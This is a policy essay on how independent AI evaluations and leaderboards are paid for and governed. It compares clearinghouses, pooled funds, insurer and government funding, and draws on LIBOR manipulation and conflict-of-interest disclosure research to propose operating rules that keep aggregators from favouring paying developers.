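### A clearinghouse and a pooled fund for AI

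The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) applies the idea to AI. Developers that opted in would pay fees to a new federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, use the fees to fund them, and assign a firm to each audit.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) earlier proposed a private version. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their investment in general-purpose AI to a common fund. For each of the largest companies at the time, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million. Donors could also contribute. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, and would rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period.

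| | Developer hires the evaluator | Clearinghouse | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money | The developer | Developers that opt in | Mainly leading developers |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The clearinghouse | The fund |
| Who governs the arrangement | The two parties, by contract | The federal government | An independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society |
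| Can a developer stay out? | Yes | Yes, since joining is optional | Yes, unless a law or contract binds it |

In both proposals, the developer's money goes through an intermediary before it reaches the evaluator. But the developer still controls access to its unreleased models and internal records, so it could obstruct an evaluator it had not chosen. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

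Pooling only partly reduces an evaluator's dependence on one company, because there are so few leading developers. Suppose one developer invests $100 billion, five others invest $20 billion each, and all six pay 0.05% of their investment into a fund that ten evaluators share equally. The fund receives $100 million, half of it from the largest developer. If a harsh report raised the chance of that developer leaving by 10 percentage points, the fund would lose $5 million on average, or $500,000 for each evaluator. An evaluator with a direct $10 million contract would lose $1 million on average at the same risk.

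In this example, pooling halves the evaluator's incentive to be lenient, but it also gives the fund's managers, who choose the evaluators, a $5 million incentive to avoid offending one company. If 200 equal contributors supplied the same $100 million, the average loss would be only $50,000 for the fund and $5,000 for each evaluator. There aren't 200 leading AI developers, so a better remedy would be to make contributions binding for several years or require them by law.

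An optional scheme also has the same selection problem as ratings shopping. Developers that expect good results will join, while those that expect bad ones can stay out or hire their own evaluator. A public list of members would help if buyers treated a developer's absence from it as a warning. Mandatory membership would help more, but only if it were enforced. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit each year, even though they risked closure for not filing.

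**Governing the pool.** Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, bring the members together and provide the initial money for the fund. An independent non-profit would run it, as the Meridian Institute initially did for the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund. The rated developers would not pick evaluators case by case, but they might well have a large say in who wrote the fund's rules. One safeguard, modeled on Franken's rating board, would be to give a majority of the votes to people who rely on the reports. For AI, these could include business customers, insurers and consumer groups.

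The clearinghouse would depend more on politicians. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and presents supervised private auditors as a way for agencies to keep a useful role. But an administration could press a clearinghouse to send a favoured company a friendlier auditor, just as it could press an agency to soften its own tests. Choosing among accredited firms at random and publishing a record of each draw would make this much harder.

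### Insurers, readers and governments as payers

Evaluations can be funded by someone other than the developers. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Insurers pay when people are hurt, so they gain from accurate warnings, and they have no car sales to protect. Manufacturers can still build for the test, however. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which the driver's-side front corner hits a barrier. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one performed well enough to earn a good rating. Insurer funding had kept the ratings neutral between manufacturers, but manufacturers had still strengthened mainly the side that the institute tested.

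An insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover, which may be a small part of the harm from an AI system. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a failure causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $49 billion. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less to developers that pass credible assessments. They concede that this will be difficult because an AI failure could affect many countries at once, and that it depends on clear laws about who must pay for the harm.

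Consumer Reports, an American non-profit magazine and testing organisation, gets most of its money from readers and donors. It accepts no advertising and anonymously buys the products it tests from shops, so a manufacturer cannot send it a specially prepared sample. Artificial Analysis uses unnamed accounts for the same purpose with released AI models, but nobody can buy access to an unreleased one. Reader funding has the free-rider problem that rating agencies had when investors paid them, and it favours popular subjects. Thousands of people might pay to learn which chatbot writes the best code, but few would pay for an examination of how a developer monitors its internal models.

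Governments can fund work that no audience pays for. Britain funds the AI Security Institute, and the United States funds the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). State testing can also include questions that developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a NIST programme offers independent evaluations on such blind datasets.

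The payer's politics can still influence what a state institute looks for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American government also removed "safety" from the name of its institute, now CAISI, that year. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models by the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. It ran American models through the same tests, which is good practice. One test measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but there was no equivalent test for American government narratives. CAISI may have scored every answer fairly, but its choice of that test fails the name-swap test if it would not have chosen an equivalent one when evaluating an American developer.

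Industry can also press a government to test less. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting federal officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release, if the developer agrees. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the signed order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. An adviser quoted there attributes Trump's delay in signing to objections from the industry, including the investor David Sacks. According to Newsday (2026), Trump had postponed the ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The shorter window applies equally to every developer, but it leaves testers less time to find problems.

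Outsiders could not see how the government planned to conduct these reviews. In September a group of advocates objected to a confidential process and asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some test details should stay secret, but nobody can check whether officials treat two developers alike without knowing the rules they apply to both.

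### Laws and promises that require evaluators

Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The annual schedule matters for independence because a developer that can choose its auditor can also threaten to replace it every year. In Congress, a June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a subtitle on independent verification.

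The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose AI models on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that these evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and the AI Office published its response in October. It had selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating such models, so some probably work for organisations that it will later score. These experts know the work best, but they also have a reason to prefer criteria that their organisations already meet. The AI Office says that its views may still change.

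The largest immediate demand comes from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

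The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

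If the companies hire the auditors, the accord will extend the issuer-pays model to safety. The board committee offers some protection, since an auditor could bypass the managers who run the controls and take a complaint to directors. But those directors still belong to the company being audited, which may suffer if a critical report becomes public.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how evaluators should handle conflicts of interest. Developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules could bring Schellman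 customers and exclude cheaper competitors. Her objection is still sound, because "independent" means little if each company can define it.

Her remedies would also leave developers free to choose and pay their assessors. American financial auditing works roughly this way. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned millions from it in consulting fees, Congress created a non-profit overseer in 2002 that decides which firms may audit public companies and can fine those firms. Three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not do so. Accreditation of this kind can remove incompetent auditors, but an auditor with a certificate, which all of Gujarat's auditors had, can still lose a client by being strict.

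### Whether there are enough evaluators to assign

Having a third body assign evaluators works only if it has several suitable ones to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and auditors offered to audit more plants than the new rules covered. AI has far fewer evaluators. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its workshop, and the AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members.

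Finding enough staff may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. If each of the accord's six signatories needed six assessments a year as large as METR's study of Anthropic, the total would be 972 person-weeks, or about 21 people working full time. It is harder to find people with the right skills and no ties to the developer. If four organisations can test whether a model helps to make biological weapons, but one sells services to the developer and another employs several people who recently left it, only two remain. The developer could then guess its evaluator correctly half the time. A stricter conflict rule might leave only one organisation, so there would be no choice of evaluator.

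This shortage is not new. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a comment by Anthropic that most people skilled in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses worked inside private AI labs. It also quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, which warned that companies might avoid hiring rigorous auditors. If they do, those auditors have less money to train new staff.

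A pool could increase the supply of evaluators as well as allocate it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the clearinghouse to support new auditing firms, and a guaranteed fee would let a small firm hire specialists before it had won any clients. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would require evaluators to have strong internal security and a record of testing models for weaknesses. These conditions are sensible for anyone handling an unreleased model, but they favour organisations that developers have already given access. A newcomer could build a record by first working on released models, or by repeating part of an established evaluator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

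Accounting and cybersecurity firms could also add staff quickly. Desai points out that they know how to examine controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave, and that neither background qualifies someone for every part of an assessment. A clearinghouse could therefore assign mixed teams. It could also keep a team with the same developer for two or three years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The team could then use what it learns about the developer in more assessments, but it would also have more time to form friendships with the developer's staff.

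## Operating rules and outside audits of the aggregator

Separating the payer from the evaluator usually requires a law or an agreement among competitors, but an aggregator can adopt stricter operating rules on its own. It could copy the detailed rules that financial regulators wrote after banks manipulated the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), an interest rate that affected the value of contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

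### How banks moved LIBOR

Each day, the 16 banks on the dollar LIBOR panel each estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks. The data company Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. The banks also held contracts whose value depended on the result.

Discarding the extremes limited how far one bank could move LIBOR, but didn't prevent a bank from moving it. Suppose a bank's honest figure would fall among the middle eight, but the bank submits a very low one instead. Thomson Reuters discards the low figure, and the figure that would have been fourth-lowest enters the average. If that figure is one basis point (0.01 percentage points) below the bank's honest one, LIBOR falls by an eighth of a basis point. In March 2006 a trader at Barclays told the person who submitted the bank's figures that about $80 billion of the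 desk's contracts depended on the next three-month rate. An eighth of a basis point on that sum is worth $250,000 over three months.

The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays lists at least 173 requests from traders for particular dollar submissions between 2005 and 2009. The regulator compared 111 requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% matched, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. Some would have matched by chance, but messages such as one submitter's reply to a trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", are harder to explain innocently.

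During the financial crisis, Barclays also lowered its figures for a reason unrelated to trading. Journalists took a high submission as a sign that a bank was in trouble, so managers told submitters to reduce theirs. Supervisors received some hints of this practice, known as lowballing. Internal auditors later examined 97,000 of the regulator's documents and found 26 that referred to lowballing or could have been read that way, according to the FCA, the regulator's successor. The clearest signs about a particular bank came in telephone calls from Barclays itself in March and April 2008.

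Barclays paid £59.5 million in Britain and $200 million to the CFTC in the United States. A dozen banks and brokerages paid almost $10 billion in fines worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hayes Libor Win Puts Fraud Convictions in Scandal at Risk* (2025). The criminal cases have largely failed. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025, since updated) records nine British convictions over LIBOR and its euro equivalent, eight of which the courts had overturned by October 2026.

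The summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) explains why the first two convictions were quashed. A bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and several figures could be honest answers. The trial judge in Hayes's case had told the jury that any thought of trading advantage made a submission dishonest as a matter of law, when the jury should have decided whether the submitter believed the figure. The court added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted.

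AI evaluators also make choices that have more than one defensible answer, such as which prompt to use or whether AI caused a harm. An evaluator who always picks the answer that suits a customer may never publish a figure that anyone can prove false. Rules that limit evaluators' discretion and their motive to favor customers in advance are therefore more useful than a ban on dishonest scores.

### What the regulators asked for

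The *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), published by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, set out 19 principles for organisations that run benchmarks. Where possible, a benchmark should rest on real transactions instead of opinions. The pay of the people who calculate it should not depend on its level. The operator should explain important changes in method and give users time to comment. Banks and others that submit figures should follow a code of conduct that encourages them to submit all relevant data and discourages them from dropping out. An independent auditor should check the operator's compliance, and the operator should keep records of its data and judgements for five years, including who made each decision.

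IOSCO's principles are voluntary, and most of its members did not regulate benchmark operators when it wrote them. IOSCO asks operators to publish a yearly statement of how far they comply and to explain any departures. A small operator may, for example, explain that it has too few staff to separate their duties and describe what it does instead, and an incident database with two editors could do the same.

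### Nine rules for an AI aggregator

The closest existing model for several of these rules is the face recognition test run by NIST, the American standards institute. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with images the developers have not seen. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* bars anonymous entries and commits NIST to publishing all results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software.

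| Rule | Tilt it blocks | Main cost | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits on submissions | Extra attempts for large developers | Less feedback for developers with many products | NIST |
| Registration before testing | Attempts that leave no trace | Developers reveal their plans | NIST; MLPerf, privately |
| No withdrawal of scores | Selective disclosure | Some developers stay away | NIST; Arena, for released models only |
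| Exact version labels | Credit for a version that nobody can buy | Cluttered tables | MLPerf |
| Equal data access | Extra training material for some developers | Less data to sell or share | NIST, which gives training images to nobody |
| Dated changes of method | Changes timed to help one party | Slower repairs | Arena, in a public log since July 2025 |
| Firewall between sales and scoring | Favours for customers | More staff | American credit rating agencies, under SEC rules |
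| Corrections and appeals | Corrections only for developers with influence | Staff time | MLPerf, before publication |
| Published list of payers | Hidden financial ties | Customers may object | Transluce, in part |

The first three rules depend on each other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that each developer is limited to one submission every four months to save computing and to slow down tuning to the test. NIST has kept this limit, which allows about three attempts a year. By comparison, Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard before Llama 4. Even with this limit, a developer that could hide two of its three results would gain about 0.85 standard deviations from luck, on average, if the versions were equally good.

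A company could evade the limit by entering again through a subsidiary. NIST makes this harder by requiring an organisational email address and a substantial website, though a large company could easily supply both.

MLPerf, the set of computer speed tests in which competitors review each other's entries, has no firm rule against withdrawing results. Under rules from around 2024, participants must register at least eight weeks before the deadline. On deadline day, the chair circulates a summary of the results, and participants then have almost three weeks to withdraw some or all of theirs. A chipmaker that learns it has lost can withdraw before the public sees the comparison. Because the committee's deliberations are confidential, readers may never know that it took part.

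To keep a record of private tests while protecting launch plans, an AI leaderboard could list each test under a codename on the day it starts, then add the developer's name and the score when the model is released, or after a year if it is still unreleased. Medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005, for much the same reason.

Version labels need more detail than a model's name. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to identify differences in version, category and verified status. For a language model, ISED asks evaluators to report the version, the settings and any system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question). Arena lets developers choose the system prompt, so two entries for the same model could behave differently. A literally accurate label can still be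 inadequate, as with the word "Experimental" in the name of the Llama 4 entry that Willison quotes.

An aggregator can easily publish dated changes to its methods, but making those changes neutral is harder. Artificial Analysis numbers each version of its index (5.0.1, for example), so readers know which scores they can compare. But dating a change doesn't give anyone a chance to object beforehand. Advance notice does, though an operator that discovers leaked test questions cannot reasonably wait a month. It could fix the urgent problem immediately, publish the ranking under both the old and new methods, and take comments afterwards.

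Evaluators also need to record changes they make during a test. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends scoring all models by the same criteria but allows evaluators to adapt prompts to get the best from each model. An evaluator who revised the prompt ten times for one developer and once for another could favour the first while scoring both by the same criteria. The guidance recommends documenting every revision and its effect. Setting a fixed number of revisions per model would be safer than documentation alone.

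Someone other than the original scorer should decide appeals, and IOSCO asks for this and for any resulting change to be published. Developers with large staffs will find and report more errors in their own scores than those with small staffs. The operator can counter this by checking every model for an error once anyone reports it, as Hugging Face did when it corrected its mathematics test.

### Firewalls and the laboratory standard

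An aggregator needs a firewall between the staff who sell services and those who decide results. Artificial Analysis (2025), for example, advertises a launch service to AI developers that includes "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation", and it ranks the same developers on its public site. This is not evidence of favouritism, but an employee who has promised a client a successful launch should have no say in how the client's model is scored.

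Pay can undermine a firewall even if nobody receives a sales bonus. In October, Arena was valued at $3.1 billion, or 31 times its annual revenue of $100 million. If it lost a customer worth $5 million a year and that ratio held, the company's value would fall by $155 million, and a scorer with a 0.1% stake would lose $155,000. Any start-up that pays its staff partly in shares has this problem, however it organises them. Paying scorers only in cash would remove it, though the start-up might then struggle to hire them.

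The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, makes a laboratory responsible for resisting commercial and financial pressure. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from ownership, contracts and staff relationships, and be able to show how it removes or reduces them. People who were not involved in the disputed work must decide complaints about it, or review the decision. Accreditation bodies inspect laboratories against the standard.

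An AI aggregator could meet all these clauses and still publish a biased ranking. The standard allows customers to pay for their own tests and normally requires the laboratory to keep their results confidential. These rules suit a factory checking its steel, but they also let an AI developer commission ten tests and publicise only one. The standard is a reasonable minimum for how an aggregator runs each test, but the aggregator also needs the rules on registration and withdrawal to govern what the public sees.

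### Boards, sales and closures

Somebody has to enforce the rules against the operator's own management. IOSCO asks operators to set up an oversight body and to publish its members' conflicts of interest and how members are chosen and removed. The power of removal matters most, because if the chief executive can dismiss members at will, one who objects to a favour for a large customer may be removed before the next meeting. Fixed terms, with removal only for stated reasons and by a vote of the other members, would give more protection.

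Rated parties know the technology and notice unfair rules quickly, so there is a case for giving them seats. MLPerf gives them nearly all the power. Each participating company has one vote, even on its own entry, and outsiders vote only to break a tie. If no outsider can or will, a random number generator breaks it. On an AI leaderboard, that much power could let large developers write rules that disadvantage smaller ones. Giving rated parties three of nine seats, with one reserved for small developers and no vote on individual results, would keep most of their expertise without giving them control. Several outside bodies, such as universities and customers' associations, could appoint the other six members, so that neither the owner nor the existing members chose the majority.

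A sale of the aggregator can undo these safeguards. In 2013 the British Bankers' Association agreed to hand LIBOR to NYSE Euronext for £1. The new operator was not a bank, but it had its own conflict of interest because it owned the London exchange where traders bought and sold futures that settled on LIBOR. For such conflicts, IOSCO recommends an independent oversight body whose members counterbalance the owner. An AI aggregator's charter could go further by barring any sale to a rated party unless the independent board members approve it.

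If the aggregator becomes insolvent, whoever winds it up has to raise money for its creditors. A developer might well be the highest bidder for private test questions or years of voting records, and a promise in an old policy may not prevent the sale. It is safer for the aggregator to place these materials with a university or a separate trust while it is still solvent. Published data, such as the Open LLM Leaderboard's results, need less protection because anybody can keep a copy.

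IOSCO also wants a written plan for ending a benchmark, which could include running the old and new versions side by side. LIBOR needed such a transition. Banks stopped submitting figures for the main dollar rates in June 2023, and most new dollar contracts now use a rate calculated from actual overnight loans.

### Testing for tilt from outside

An outsider who suspects favouritism could submit the same system under two names. If both names belong to the same company, however, the test measures only random error. LMArena gave this explanation when Cohere's two identical models received different scores. A better test would enter one copy through a paying customer and the other through a company that pays nothing. With 3,000 votes on each copy, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the test could reliably detect only a large bias. It would also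 require a customer willing to deceive its supplier, perhaps in breach of its contract.

Another approach is to compare the aggregator's scores with those on other leaderboards, before and after some developers become customers. Jiang and colleagues tested S&P's ratings this way, using Moody's as the baseline. They had hundreds of bonds to compare, whereas a test in AI would have perhaps six to ten leading developers.

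Suppose n developers are ranked, half of them become customers, and the change in each developer's score relative to other leaderboards has a standard deviation of σ for reasons unrelated to payment. The smallest average favour that the comparison would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

(t₁ + t₂) × 2σ/√n

The values t₁ and t₂ come from a standard statistical table and are larger for small samples. With six developers they are 2.78 and 0.94. If σ is 15 points, the result is 3.72 × 30/√6, or about 46 points.

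| Developers compared | Smallest favour detected 80% of the time | Win rate it would give against an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46 points | 57% |
| 8 | 36 points | 55% |
| 10 | 30 points | 54% |
| 100 | 8 points | 51% |

Detecting a favour of five points would take about 285 developers. The 15-point σ is only illustrative, but a simple count also shows that six developers are too few. There are 20 ways to choose three customers from six developers, so even the most suspicious pattern, in which the three customers have the three largest increases, would arise by chance one time in 20. Collecting more votes would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few companies. A large difference would not prove favouritism either, since developers may become customers just as they prepare a model that voters like.

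Checking individual records is far more powerful. Turning 1% of a model's votes from losses into wins would raise its score by about 7 points against equal opponents, which the comparison above would almost certainly miss. But an auditor who checked 300 of the model's votes at random would find at least one altered vote 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The auditor would need to choose the sample and have original logs that the scoring staff could not edit. On a fixed test, the auditor could instead rerun a random sample of questions. Neither check would reveal that the operator had chosen a convenient test or given a customer extra private attempts. The rules in the earlier table address those favours, and an auditor can verify compliance with most of them from the operator's records without estimating anything. As with other evaluators, a third body should choose the auditor where possible.

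### When disclosure backfires

Publishing a list of payers is probably the easiest of the nine rules to follow, but disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and $24 if it was disclosed.

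The people receiving the advice discounted it after the disclosure, but by too little. Their estimates rose from about $17 to $18, and they earned less money. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, and may also have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

Later experiments found that disclosure worked better under different conditions. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and many of those who would have to disclose it turned it down. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisees could penalise the adviser. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could also reduce bias where professional norms put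 the client first.

The coin experiment is a poor match for an aggregator in some ways. Its advisers had no reputation to protect, and nobody could inspect their evidence. A leaderboard that publishes its logs cannot exaggerate so freely, and its readers can move to a competitor. But an aggregator that gets nearly all its income from rated parties cannot decline the conflict of interest, as the advisers in *Nothing to Declare* could.

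A useful list would name each payer, what it bought, when it became a customer and roughly what share of the aggregator's income it provides. Outsiders need the dates to compare the aggregator's conduct before and after each payer became a customer, and the shares show which customer the aggregator depends on most. Developers may not want competitors to know that they are testing a new model, so the aggregator could publish the list after a six-month delay.
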